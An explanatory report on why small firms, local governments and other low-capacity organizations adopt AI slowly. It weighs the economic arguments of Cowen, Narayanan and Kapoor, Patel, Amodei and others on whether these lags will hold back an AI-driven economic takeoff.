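# Slow adoption in low-capacity organizations and what it means for AI takeoff forecasts

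## What adoption lags, low-capacity organizations and takeoff mean

Small firms, local governments and other organizations with little money or technical skill adopted computers, the internet and online services later than large companies did, and many never used them much. Artificial intelligence may spread the same way, in which case its effects could reach the wider economy years after powerful systems exist, and some organizations might fall behind permanently. Anyone who forecasts an AI "takeoff", a sudden acceleration in AI progress or economic growth, therefore has to make an assumption about slow adopters, even if they don't state it.

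An adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming available and a given organization using it. Diffusion is the spread of the technology across all its possible users, so a diffusion curve aggregates many individual adoption lags.

### Low-capacity organizations

A low-capacity organization is short of the money, technical staff, management time or usable data it needs to put a new technology to work. Lacking just one of these can make an organization low-capacity. A dental practice may have the money for an AI scheduling system but nobody with a free week to set it up. A town council may have a keen manager but forty years of planning records on paper.

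Management researchers have an older term for much the same thing, absorptive capacity, which Cohen and Levinthal defined as an organization's ability to recognize, assimilate and apply knowledge from outside. Costa (2026), in *The Deployment Wall*, argues that since nearly any firm can now rent the same leading AI models, differences in absorptive capacity must explain why some firms get results and others don't. This goes too far, because firms also differ in how much of their work a model can do. A law office and a roofing contractor with equally good managers would not gain equally. But absorptive capacity does matter more when nearly every firm can use the same models.

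Statistical agencies sort organizations by headcount, which is in every payroll record, rather than by capacity, so nearly all the evidence on slow adopters is about small firms. Headcount is a reasonable proxy for capacity on average, but it is wrong in many particular cases. For example, a software company of ten people may have all four resources and still rank below a hospital with six thousand staff that runs a deficit, keeps patient records in several systems that cannot exchange data, and has an IT department that spends all its time keeping those systems running.

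AI use among American businesses does not rise steadily with size. According to the US Small Business Administration Office of Advocacy's *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026), 11.4% of businesses with more than 250 employees used AI between September 2024 and August 2025, compared with 8.2% of those with fewer than five. The average for all businesses was 7.6%, so the rate for those in between must have been lower than for the smallest. Costa offers a possible reason, which is that a very small organization with simple data and few regulations may have less to overcome than a large regulated one. This fits the pattern, but it is a hypothesis, since Costa works for an IT-services company and built the framework from experience on client projects and other people's surveys.

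### How much of the economy they make up

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Provides Resources, Data Tools, Website for Small Businesses* (2026) reports that in 2023 the United States had 5.58 million firms with 1 to 499 employees and another 30.4 million businesses with no employees. The businesses without employees are tiny. Their combined revenue of nearly $1.8 trillion equals 6.4% of gross domestic product (GDP), and even this overstates their share of the economy, because revenue includes the cost of goods and services they bought from others and GDP does not.

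Firms with fewer than 500 employees had 62.3 million workers in 2022, or 45.9% of private-sector employees, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy. They paid 38.7% of private payroll and took in 35.0% of receipts. The office's *Small Businesses Generate 44 Percent of U.S. Economic Activity* (2019) shows small businesses' share of GDP falling from 48.0% in 1998 to 43.5% in 2014, the last year in the series, because output grew faster at large businesses. If the trend continued, the share is lower today.

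Most people would not call a firm of 499 people small, and the cut-off varies. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Small firms accounted for half of net job creation* (2026) uses a cut-off of 250 employees and still puts small firms' share of private employment since 1993 at slightly less than half. A lower cut-off should produce a lower share, so the two agencies probably group workplaces into firms differently. The American figures don't support an estimate much more precise than "a bit under half."

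European statistics use a much lower size cutoff for small firms. Eurostat (2025), the European Union's statistical office, found that firms with fewer than 50 people had 48% of business employment in 2023 and produced 35% of value added, which is output minus the cost of bought-in goods and services. Large firms, with 250 people or more, had 37% of employment and produced 49% of value added. These shares imply that a worker in a small firm produces about 55% as much value added as a worker in a large one. Small firms' share of employment was similar in 2024, at 48.5%, or 80 million people, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Large enterprises dominate EU economy despite small number* (2025).

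Small firms' share of employment varies widely by industry. In the United States, they employ 80.7% of construction workers and 62.8% of hotel and restaurant workers, but 43.7% of workers in health care and social assistance and 26.8% in the information industry, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *2025 Small Business Profile*. Slow adoption by small firms would therefore affect construction, hotels and restaurants much more than the information industry.

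The public sector had 23.3 million of the 159.3 million U.S. payroll jobs outside farming in October 2026, or 14.6%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Local government had 15.2 million of these jobs, more than half of them in education. Across OECD countries, government averaged 18.4% of total employment in 2023, with Norway at 30.1% and Chile, Japan and Korea below 10%, according to the OECD's *Employment in general government*.

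If US firms with fewer than 500 employees still have 45.9% of private payroll jobs, they have about 62 million jobs. Adding local government brings the total to 78 million, or 49% of all payroll jobs. This is only a rough estimate of employment in low-capacity organizations, because it includes quick, well-run software firms and leaves out struggling hospital chains and state agencies.

### Three different lags

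People use "adoption" for at least three events, which can lie years apart. Take a wholesaler of plumbing parts with sixty staff.

The lag until first use ends when someone at a firm uses AI for work, such as a clerk at a wholesaler who asks a chatbot to draft a reply to a supplier's email. This can happen very early. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI had spread faster than the personal computer did, with at least 700 million people using leading systems every week. But that figure counts individual users, and the clerk's use of a chatbot has changed almost nothing about how the wholesaler runs.

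The lag until deep use ends when AI is part of the firm's ordinary routine. For example, software reads incoming orders, checks them against stock and drafts the invoices, and staff handle the exceptions. Depth of use means how far an adopter has built a technology into its work. Deep use requires what economists call co-invention, the changes to work, software and skills that a user must devise to benefit from a technology it has bought. At a wholesaler, somebody has to clean up the parts catalogue and decide who is responsible for a wrong invoice. No vendor can do all of this in advance, because every wholesaler's catalogue has different problems. Everett Rogers, whose theory of innovation diffusion Costa summarizes, placed most failures in these stages, after an organization has decided to adopt.

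Measured productivity takes even longer to rise. Productivity is output per hour of work. The months staff spend on the catalogue count as hours worked immediately, while the extra output comes later, so the firm's measured productivity can fall before it rises. In public bodies, the improvement may barely appear in the statistics. Many countries' national accounts value a good part of public services at what they cost to provide. Under that method, a council that processes permits twice as fast with the same staff shows no gain in output.

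These distinctions matter when reading surveys. A question such as "did your business use AI in the last two weeks?" measures first use, but growth in output depends mostly on deep use. Adoption rates also depend on whether the survey counts firms or workers. Suppose a town has 99 firms with five workers each and one firm with 505. If only the large firm uses AI, adoption is 1% of firms, but employment-weighted adoption, the share of workers employed by firms that use the technology, is just over 50%. The weighted figure is usually closer to what an economist wants, although it treats all 505 workers as if AI had affected their jobs.

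### The S-shaped curve

Adoption over time tends to follow an S: a slow start, a steep middle, and a long flattening as the last users come in. The usual formula is the logistic curve,

a(t) = K / (1 + exp(-r(t - t0)))

Here a(t) is the share of organizations using the technology at time t, and K is the share that will ever use it. The midpoint t0 is the date at which adoption reaches half of K, and r sets the speed. The yearly increase is proportional to both the share that has already adopted and the share of eventual adopters still to come. Adoption therefore grows slowly at first, when there are few users to learn from, and slows again near the end, when hardly anyone is left to persuade.

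A convenient measure of speed is the time adoption takes to rise from 10% to 90% of its final level, K. The term exp(-r(t - t0)) equals 9 when adoption is at 10% of K, ln(9)/r years before the midpoint, and 1/9 when adoption is at 90%, ln(9)/r years after it. The rise therefore takes 2 ln(9)/r years, or about 4.39/r. That is about ten years when r = 0.44 per year and three years when r = 1.46.

Forecasters of AI adoption mostly have data from the early part of the adoption curve, which reveals very little about K, the share of firms that will eventually adopt. Suppose two technologies have the same growth rate, r = 0.44 per year, but one will eventually reach 45% of firms and the other 90%, with the second reaching its midpoint 1.6 years later. When the first is at 4.0%, the second is at 4.2%. A survey could not distinguish them at that point, even though the second will eventually reach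 twice as many firms.

The same formula can describe gaps between large and small organizations. Small ones might start later (a larger t0), climb more slowly (a smaller r), or level off lower (a smaller K). Only a lower K leaves a permanent gap. If it also leaves small organizations stuck at low productivity, the result is a dual economy, with a highly productive part, a lasting low-productivity part, and little movement between them. A wide gap in any one year is poor evidence for a dual economy, because fast diffusion can also produce a wide gap temporarily. If every organization eventually adopts but small ones run two years behind, the gap never exceeds 22 percentage points with the ten-year climb. With the three-year climb, it peaks at 62 points and then closes quickly.

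### Capability takeoff and economic takeoff

A capability takeoff is a rapid rise in what AI systems can do. An economic takeoff is a rapid rise in the growth rate of actual output. Its most dramatic version is explosive growth, in which world output grows by more than about 30% a year. At 30%, the world economy would double about every two years and eight months. Forecasting models differ in how they measure the two kinds of takeoff. Adoption lags affect the two very differently.

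Adoption lags slow an economic takeoff because AI raises output only when organizations use it. Suppose AI doubles the output of any organization that uses it deeply, and that such organizations account for a share a(t) of the economy, measured by their output before adoption. Total output is then (1 + a(t)) times what it would otherwise have been. As a(t) rises from 10% to 90%, output rises from 1.1 to 1.9 times that baseline, a gain of 73%. With the same technology, this gain adds about 5.6% a year to growth if the rise takes ten years, and 20% a year if it takes three. Even the faster case falls short of explosive growth on average, unless AI keeps improving what adopters can do while it spreads.

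This sum assumes that extra output from fast organizations can fully replace output from slow ones, which is often false. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one good or task makes up for less of another. When it is below 1, the scarce one limits the total. For example, an architect with AI can finish the drawings for a house in an afternoon, but the house can't be completed until an electrician wires it. If the slow organizations do work like the electrician's, total output will rise by less than the simple sum implies.

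A takeoff in AI capabilities does not depend on how quickly low-capacity organizations adopt AI. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress between now and 2030 will slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, and they give the example that AI systems could cause an acceleration by speeding up AI research. That research happens inside a few companies with ample money, engineers and data, so slow adoption elsewhere, such as at a dental practice with no free week, does not delay it.

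Slow adopters can still affect AI capability indirectly. Their subscriptions help pay for computing power. Investors lend and buy shares based on expected sales, and might invest less if sales to half the economy came late. Everyday use also produces data about where systems fail, which developers can train on. The size of these effects depends on how easily large customers and patient investors can make up the shortfall. An AI company loses little revenue when a small firm that would have made only shallow use of its product doesn't subscribe.

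The dispute is mainly about economic takeoff. One side holds that output cannot speed up much, however capable AI becomes, while around half of all jobs are in organizations that may need a decade or more to change how they work. The other side expects AI to remove most of the causes of delay, or expects fast organizations to grow so quickly and take over so much of the work that the slow ones no longer matter to total output.

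## The case that slow organizations will hold back growth

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, expects AI to add about half a percentage point to annual economic growth, raising the US rate from 2% to 2.5%. He has few doubts about the technology. In a 2024 interview, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that most economists are "out to lunch" on the promise of AI, and that he trusts AI researchers on what their systems will do. But he also trusts the people who study how fast new technologies spread, and he says they never expect a rapid takeoff.

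### Cowen's argument

Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, starts with the cost disease, which the economists William Baumol and William Bowen described in the 1960s. A string quartet needs as many players and as many minutes for a piece by Beethoven as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker produces many times more in the same time. Factory wages rise with output, and the quartet has to raise its pay too or lose its players, so its costs rise even though its productivity doesn't. If people keep buying services like this, the services take a growing share of spending, and growth in the whole economy falls towards the rate of the sectors where productivity grows slowly. Cowen expects rapid AI progress in some industries to strengthen this effect.

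Many of the slow parts of the economy are governmental or depend on government subsidies, and Cowen thinks they will take a long time to adopt AI or use it well. His evidence is mostly personal experience. For example, he told someone who works in AI that sitting in on a university's faculty senate would be enough to convince them.

Cowen's estimate of how much of the economy is sluggish has barely changed. With Patel, he put government consumption at 18% of the American economy, health care at almost 20% and education at 6% or 7%. He added an unknown amount for nonprofits and estimated the total at half, warning that the numbers were guesses. He said at least 40% and maybe 50% in an interview with Joel Hellermark, founder of the AI company Sana, published by Sana as *AI will change everything, just not all at once*. Lichtenberg (2026) reported the same range from a talk that May in *Top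 economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*. The lower figure is easier to defend because the categories overlap. For example, a public school counts as both government and education, and a nonprofit hospital as both health care and nonprofit.

Cowen's sluggish half only partly overlaps with the small firms and local governments that have about 49% of American jobs. Local government is in both groups, but a roofing contractor is only in the small-firm group and a large research university is only in Cowen's. The university has money and clever staff but may have little reason to change, since students and funders will mostly stay if it doesn't. Cowen makes a similar point about companies when he tells Hellermark that Indian outsourcing firms know they must master AI or perish, while most American firms outside technology haven't realized they need to adapt. If lack of capacity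 and lack of pressure both cause delay, well over half of the economy could be slow to adopt AI.

Even so, a slow half of the economy would not be enough to hold growth to 2.5%. If that half grew at 2% while the other half grew at 38%, total growth would start at 20%. For total growth to be 2.5%, the fast half could grow at only 3%. So Cowen's argument also requires AI to run into obstacles inside organizations that are eager to use it.

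One of his examples is drug development. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still approves drugs at its old pace, approval limits the number of new medicines and the extra ideas barely help. Energy supply and staff who hate AI can limit output in the same way.

Cowen draws a more extreme version from the O-ring model. In his telling, the worst performer sets the productivity of the whole team, and where AI does well the worst performer will soon be a human. A smarter model then adds little, because the people working with it can't use the extra intelligence. He makes an exception for specialized calculations that an AI system can do without people. His argument depends heavily on how narrow that exception is, since human limits don't hold back an AI system that runs a whole process. When Hellermark raised this, Cowen agreed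 that call centers would be much more fully automated within ten years, but said they are a small part of the economy. He expects people to stay involved in most of the economy for another 20 or 30 years, because someone has to do physical tasks, persuade customers, accept legal liability and deal with politics.

New firms built around AI could take business from the slow ones. Cowen accepts this but says it can take a generation, and he gave Patel a figure of about 30 years. Even that may be optimistic for many of the organizations on his list, because startups can't replace institutions such as county governments.

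Cowen calls his estimate of half a point "very much a guess," but he does have a precedent. He says better software and inventory management raised American productivity growth by about that much between 1995 and 1998. He grants that AI is far better than 1990s software, but thinks the constraint is human adoption, not quality. He also points out that North American growth has rarely been far from 2% through centuries of new technology. He can't explain this, and thinks anyone else who can't should be wary of forecasts far from 2%.

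Cowen says that an extra half a percentage point of annual growth, compounded, makes the world very different in a few decades. But output after 30 years of 2.5% growth is only 16% higher than after 30 years of 2% growth. Most of the difference he has in mind must therefore be in things that growth statistics measure badly. For example, he thinks a cure for pancreatic cancer would barely show up in them.

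### AI as a new workforce

Patel objected that the cost disease depends on a shortage of workers. A barber's pay rises because barbers could earn more elsewhere. If AI can supply as many workers as anyone wants, every barbershop and restaurant could have a thousand times the staff, and the shortage would disappear. On this view, Cowen is wrong to treat an enormous new workforce as just another input.

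Cowen replied that the cost disease is only one case of a more general problem. If production needs five inputs and one of them, intelligence, becomes abundant, the other four limit output more tightly and each further unit of intelligence is worth less. *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog Cowen co-founded, quotes him listing energy, regulation, data, sluggish institutions and "human stupidity" as possible limits. He reminded Patel that most of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, although the intelligence needed to supply it is not scarce.

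Patel then asked what would happen if the world's labor force doubled tomorrow. Cowen wasn't sure that the growth rate would change noticeably. He agreed that a world with a tenth of today's people could not support an economy of today's size, but he thought that losing people can destroy an organization, while adding people doesn't expand it in proportion. This is the least convincing part of his case, because doubling the workforce could raise output a great deal while the newcomers found work, even if the long-run growth rate stayed the same, and the number of AI workers could keep doubling.

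He has a better answer about the barbershop, which he gave to Hellermark, not Patel. Software can't cut hair, and without general-purpose humanoid robots, most economic activity still requires people to do physical work.

AI workers might also remove the bottlenecks themselves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says the main reply from people who expect rapid diffusion is that highly capable systems could adapt to each organization, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems. Patel's example was an AI that writes the best report the FDA has ever seen. Cowen answered that a drug might then take 10 years instead of 20, with clinical trials and regulation still at the end. That is a big concession, because if everything that took 20 years took 10, it would be surprising for the growth rate to rise only from 2% to 2.5%.

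### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the economy over decades. They distinguish the invention of new AI methods from innovation, which turns methods into products people can use, and from the adoption and diffusion that follow. They argue that each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden advance in AI methods does not produce a sudden jump in output.

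Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for a World Bank conference, divided diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation, and set out how to measure each stage and what slows it:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks, or standard tests | Herding among researchers |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of people working with and without the tool | Finishing a product and making it reliable |
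| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic indicators | Changes to organizations, laws and norms |

Safety matters most where mistakes can do serious harm. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also cite a tool from Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help catch cases early. The example shows why testing matters, but it isn't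 evidence that adoption is slow, because hospitals were using the tool despite the fault.

Some faults in AI systems appear only in real use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but their development took over two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of driving. Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of an organization's knowledge is unwritten, so AI may have to learn complex tasks separately in each organization. This would be hardest for small organizations, which have fewer cases for AI to learn from.

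Organizations change even more slowly. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, and the benefits did not appear in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same gap between use and effect in an August 2024 survey, which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

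In September 2025 they gave another example in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. But use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, which shows that a vendor can remove some barriers overnight by redesigning a product. It can't remove others, such as the institutional problems that have left air traffic control with mid-20th-century technology.

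Narayanan and Kapoor used to think AI adoption feels so fast because of cognitive bias. They now think the feeling has a real cause, because new AI features reach everyone at once and people constantly have to decide whether to use them. But they think this has probably made diffusion only slightly faster.

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan again argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would affect the labor market slowly. They treated the risk of misuse separately, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to change. A day later, they and three co-authors examined Google's report that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. They criticized Google for withholding the code and logs, but accepted the project as further evidence that agents can work almost unaided for very long periods on certain tasks.

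That is hard to reconcile with what they had written six months before. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a joint statement with forecasters who expect AI to transform the world within a decade, both camps predicted that AI would not work autonomously for long periods until there was "strong AGI," meaning systems that can do virtually everything top humans can. The prediction soon proved wrong for some kinds of task. This doesn't refute the argument about slow diffusion, but it gives organizations one less reason to keep a person at every step.

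### What would count against the view

Cowen told Hellermark he would raise his forecast immediately if he saw highly inefficient institutions working as hard as they could to build AI into their operations. He thinks this is logically possible but highly unlikely. The test is useful because it depends on what the organizations do, so a more impressive AI model would not satisfy it.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, then a senior advisor at the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, discussed what evidence would favor one of their views over the other. Narayanan's tests mostly concern the technology. He said it would count against his view if skills learned in games or simulations carried over well to open-ended work, or if developers could produce a real-world skill, such as planning a wedding, almost entirely in a laboratory. He said it would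 be "a big shift" if, by 2025 or 2026, a general personal assistant worked out of the box, sending emails and booking flights well enough that people wanted to use it.

He and Kapoor have since added broader conditions. They wrote in the newsletter that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In the joint statement, they accepted that their view will have failed if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade. Because that test includes deployment, it might not settle the argument until the economy had started to change.

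Cotra's main objection was that the slowest adopters may be the wrong ones to watch. She agreed that replacing every job would take a long time, because the most conservative organizations in fields such as medicine and law would delay it. But she was concerned with where the first explosive consequences would appear. She thought AI companies might use their systems almost exclusively for further AI research, so that there would be little effect on the rest of the world until it came suddenly. Narayanan predicted that the effects elsewhere would be gradual whatever happened inside those companies. But when she asked about AI systems inside them leading teams, handling procurement and moving large sums of money, he said this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views.

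## The case that growth will not wait for slow organizations

People who expect AI to speed up growth soon make two arguments, and the second could hold even if the first fails. The first is that AI will spread through organizations faster than any earlier technology, because AI itself does much of the work of adoption. The second, closer to Cotra's, is that growth can take off while most organizations are still adopting slowly, because a few fast ones would be enough.

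### An AI worker as a new hire

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) calls the adoption lag "cope for missing capabilities," a comforting excuse for what he thinks is a weakness in the technology. He compares taking on AI with hiring. A firm that wants a new employee has to find candidates, guess which ones are good, and wait while the new person learns how the place works. An AI with human-level abilities could read all the firm's messages and files in minutes and pick up whatever the firm's other AI workers had learned. The firm would have to vet the model only once and could then run as many copies as it liked. Since firms already put up with the trouble of hiring people, Patel expects them to take on AI workers more readily.

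This argument is about AI that can do nearly everything a knowledge worker does, which Patel doesn't think exists yet. In December 2025 he expected it within a decade or two. So he takes slow adoption as a sign that current models aren't good enough, not that growth is about to jump.

Patel thinks AI models mainly lack the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel argues that developers would have to train it again for the way another laboratory prepares its slides, and again for the next small task, while a person would learn these things by doing the work. Narayanan and Kapoor say something similar about unwritten knowledge, though they expect far less from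 AI in the end.

Patel has spent years trying to build AI tools for his own podcast business, for tasks such as picking the best clips from a transcript. He rates the results at about seven out of ten and still hires people, because he can't coach a model the way he can coach an employee. A small organization with a keen, well-informed owner would use a product that worked, so the product is probably the cause of the delay here. At a dental practice where nobody has a free week, the same delay could be caused by either the product or the lack of staff time.

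He also points to AI companies' revenue, which he put at roughly 10,000 times less than the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn each year. That overstated the gap even then, since the revenue of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reached $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025 by its chief executive's account. AI revenue has grown quickly since, which must be evidence that the models are catching up if low revenue is evidence that they fall short.

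### Fast, but not instant

Patel put the hiring comparison to that chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei thinks AI will spread much faster than earlier technologies did, "but not infinitely fast." He describes two steep curves, one for what the models can do and a lagging one for their spread through the economy.

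Amodei's example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It is easy for a developer to set up, and a developer at a large company could technically start using it as soon as one at a startup. Even so, startups adopt it many months before a large company that sells food. At the large company, lawyers have to review the tool, someone has to give every user access, and it has to pass security and compliance checks. The company's leaders, who don't follow AI closely, have to be convinced that spending $50 million makes sense, and then explain to people two levels down how 3,000 developers will start using it. Old software also gets in the way, such as a program that checks code before release and no longer fits. The model can rewrite that program, he says, but someone has to tell it to. He adds that many companies want the tool so much that they now take shortcuts through their usual purchasing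 process.

Amodei's hunch was that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within one to three years. He was less sure how soon it would then generate trillions of dollars in revenue. He thought that might take another year or two, or possibly five, although he doubted it would take that long. He thought the economy might then grow by 10% to 20% a year, which is below the usual threshold for explosive growth but at least four times Cowen's 2.5%.

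Amodei sells AI, so he has a reason to predict quick adoption. His uncertainty about timing is easier to trust, because Anthropic risks losing sales by acting on it. AI companies have to order data centers a year or two ahead. Amodei said that if Anthropic committed to $1 trillion a year of computing power and its revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. The company therefore buys less than it would need if sales kept growing tenfold each year, and accepts that it may have to turn customers away. Patel thought this caution fitted someone who expected trillions of dollars in revenue in ten years. Amodei replied that he found it hard to imagine revenue reaching that level later than 2030.

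### Testing the hiring comparison

Some of the obstacles Amodei describes would shrink as AI improved. A capable AI worker could rewrite the old software without waiting for detailed instructions, and it could draft most of the compliance paperwork.

Legal review and access rights are harder to dismiss as obstacles. Human recruits also need contracts and passwords, but companies have routines for hiring people, with standard contracts, settled employment law and insurers who know roughly what a careless employee costs. They have none of this for their first AI worker. Once a company has worked out a routine, though, adding the thousandth AI worker takes almost no extra work. These obstacles should therefore delay the start of adoption at a given company but not slow it afterwards.

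Vetting a model once also has a drawback that Patel leaves out. A fault in a model is present in every copy, whereas a bad hire is only one employee, so a cautious security department may be behaving sensibly.

The comparison is weakest on persuading managers. Firms usually hire to fill an existing job, under a manager who asked for someone. Adding enough AI workers to change a company's output would also change who does what, and some of the managers who have to agree would lose staff or standing. Better AI could make the case to them more clearly, but they would still make the decision.

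Nearly all of these obstacles are specific to large companies. The plumbing wholesaler with sixty staff has no compliance department, and its owner can decide in an afternoon. It lacks a person who can work out what to do with AI, and an AI worker that could work this out for itself would fill that gap. If Patel is right about human-level AI, low-capacity organizations might gain the most from it. His comparison is weaker for businesses with no employees, since they don't routinely hire.

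Whether AI is already spreading faster than any earlier technology depends on the starting date. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) count from the first usable product, which for generative AI they take to be GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in February 2019. By the second quarter of 2026, seven years later, 45% of employed American adults used generative AI for their jobs. The internet had reached 42% by 2001, six years after it opened to business, so by this measure the two spread at about the same pace. Computers took sixteen years from the first mass-market PCs to reach 46%.

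But hardly anyone outside research used GPT-2. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, AI reached 45% in about three and a half years, faster than either. These figures count individuals, though. Only 24% of American businesses with employees were using AI in any part of their work by October 2026.

### Going around the slow organizations

The second argument assumes that Amodei and the sceptics are right about large food companies. Patel raised it when he asked Amodei what would happen if JPMorgan or Moderna turned down a data center full of geniuses. "They'll start their own company," he said.

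Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and influential version of this argument in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to develop from a chatbot into a "drop-in remote worker" that joins a company, reads its documents, messages colleagues and works independently for weeks to finish a project. Getting value from earlier models takes a lot of tedious work, because firms have to change their procedures and build software around them. He thought it plausible that drop-in workers would arrive before firms had finished that work. The economic gains would then come in a sudden jump, which he compared to a sonic boom.

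If so, an organization that ignored chatbots would have lost little, since it could skip straight to a product that needs less preparation. Slow adoption now would then be weaker evidence about later adoption than it seems.

Aschenbrenner accepted that regulation and social choices could easily slow the spread of AI in medicine and law, but he didn't think this mattered much. Once AI can do AI research, he argued, millions of automated researchers could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, and the resulting systems could then overcome the remaining obstacles to automating everything else.

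In February 2026 Amodei estimated that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's overall work by perhaps 15% to 20%, compared with 5% six months earlier. He expected this to keep rising as Anthropic removed the remaining steps that AI couldn't speed up. Patel asked why, if the gains were so large, the leading companies kept overtaking one another and none had pulled away. Amodei answered that 5% had been too small to notice and that the effect was only starting to matter.

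Better algorithms alone don't produce physical goods. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a self-described rough research note for the institute Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar (2025) tried to estimate how fast physical production could follow. They expect AI first to direct human workers, who might wear cameras and microphones and receive advice as they do manual jobs. They estimate that output would increase about 2 times from more productive workers, about 3 times from better-run firms, and about 2 times from office workers moving into manual jobs. Multiplied together and rounded, these gains would make physical output about 10 times larger.

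After that, robot factories would build more robot factories. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. With plenty of AI to do the thinking, Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that it could at first double in about one year. Because experience makes production cheaper, they expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the stock. If it doubled after every three, for example, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months, so the stock would grow 512-fold in five years and three months.

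A few capable firms are enough to start the robot stage, but the tenfold gain before it depends on slow organizations too. The largest part of that gain comes from lifting average firms towards the level of the best ones, which slow adopters find hard. Top firms are already about three times as productive as the average, and that gap persists because good methods don't spread easily. There may also be some double counting, since the best firms are more productive partly because they have better workers. Davidson and Hadshar do say that human adaptability and regulation would affect how quickly this stage went.

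Current numbers are available for one part of the build-up, computing power. In a rough mental estimate, Amodei said the AI industry was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and that the amount would roughly triple each year, to perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029. At his figure of $10 billion to $15 billion a year for each gigawatt, that is $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. A handful of companies and their suppliers could spend this even if no town council changed how it works.

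AI companies can do without slow organizations as customers for a time, but doing without them as suppliers is much harder until robots can do the work. To build a data center, an AI company still needs a building permit from the local council, a connection to the electricity grid and many electricians. Most American construction workers are in small firms. Contractors can wire a data center without using AI, and high pay will draw electricians away from other jobs, but the supply of electricians is limited.

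A small, fast-growing sector can soon come to dominate growth. Amodei worries that output might grow by 50% a year in Silicon Valley and places socially connected to it, and not much faster than now everywhere else. Suppose the fast part starts with 5% of output and the rest grows at 2% a year. Total growth is 4.4% in the first year. After five years, the fast part has about 27% of output and total growth is about 15%. After eight years, total growth is about 28%, even though the slow part is still growing at 2%.

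The calculation assumes that the fast part of the economy can keep selling more and more at the same prices, but Cowen's cost disease argument gives reason to doubt this.

### New firms built around AI

In the parts of the economy that sell to ordinary customers, the bypass argument requires new firms to grow at the expense of old ones. More firms are starting. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2025), in *Prompted to Start*, found 20% more startup formation in industries where generative AI can do more of the tasks, and a growing share of the startups sold new AI products. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, compared small areas of China by how many people skilled in AI they had before ChatGPT appeared. Areas with more of these people had a sharp rise in new firms, equal to 6.0% of all firm entry nationally. Small firms accounted for the whole increase, and the number of large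 new firms fell.

Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, found that American startups built around AI also had 25% fewer employees than other startups of the same age and industry, with similar valuations. Their sample included nearly 2,900 companies from the startup program Y Combinator, according to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*. The AI startups were smaller mainly because they build AI into their products rather than just giving AI tools to staff. An established firm can buy the tools quickly but can't so easily rebuild its product around them. Still, valuations reflect investors' hopes, which have been high for AI companies.

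In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) followed 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT. They estimate that a startup whose tasks were all exposed to AI cut its staff by 8%. The average startup had 31% of its tasks exposed, so the typical cut would be closer to 2.5%. More exposed startups became 20% more likely to reach the top quarter for sales, and 6% more startups formed in the more exposed markets. Founders who could code made the largest staff cuts, but the researchers found no clear extra effect for founders who had started companies before. Technical skill seems to matter even among young firms with no old systems to replace.

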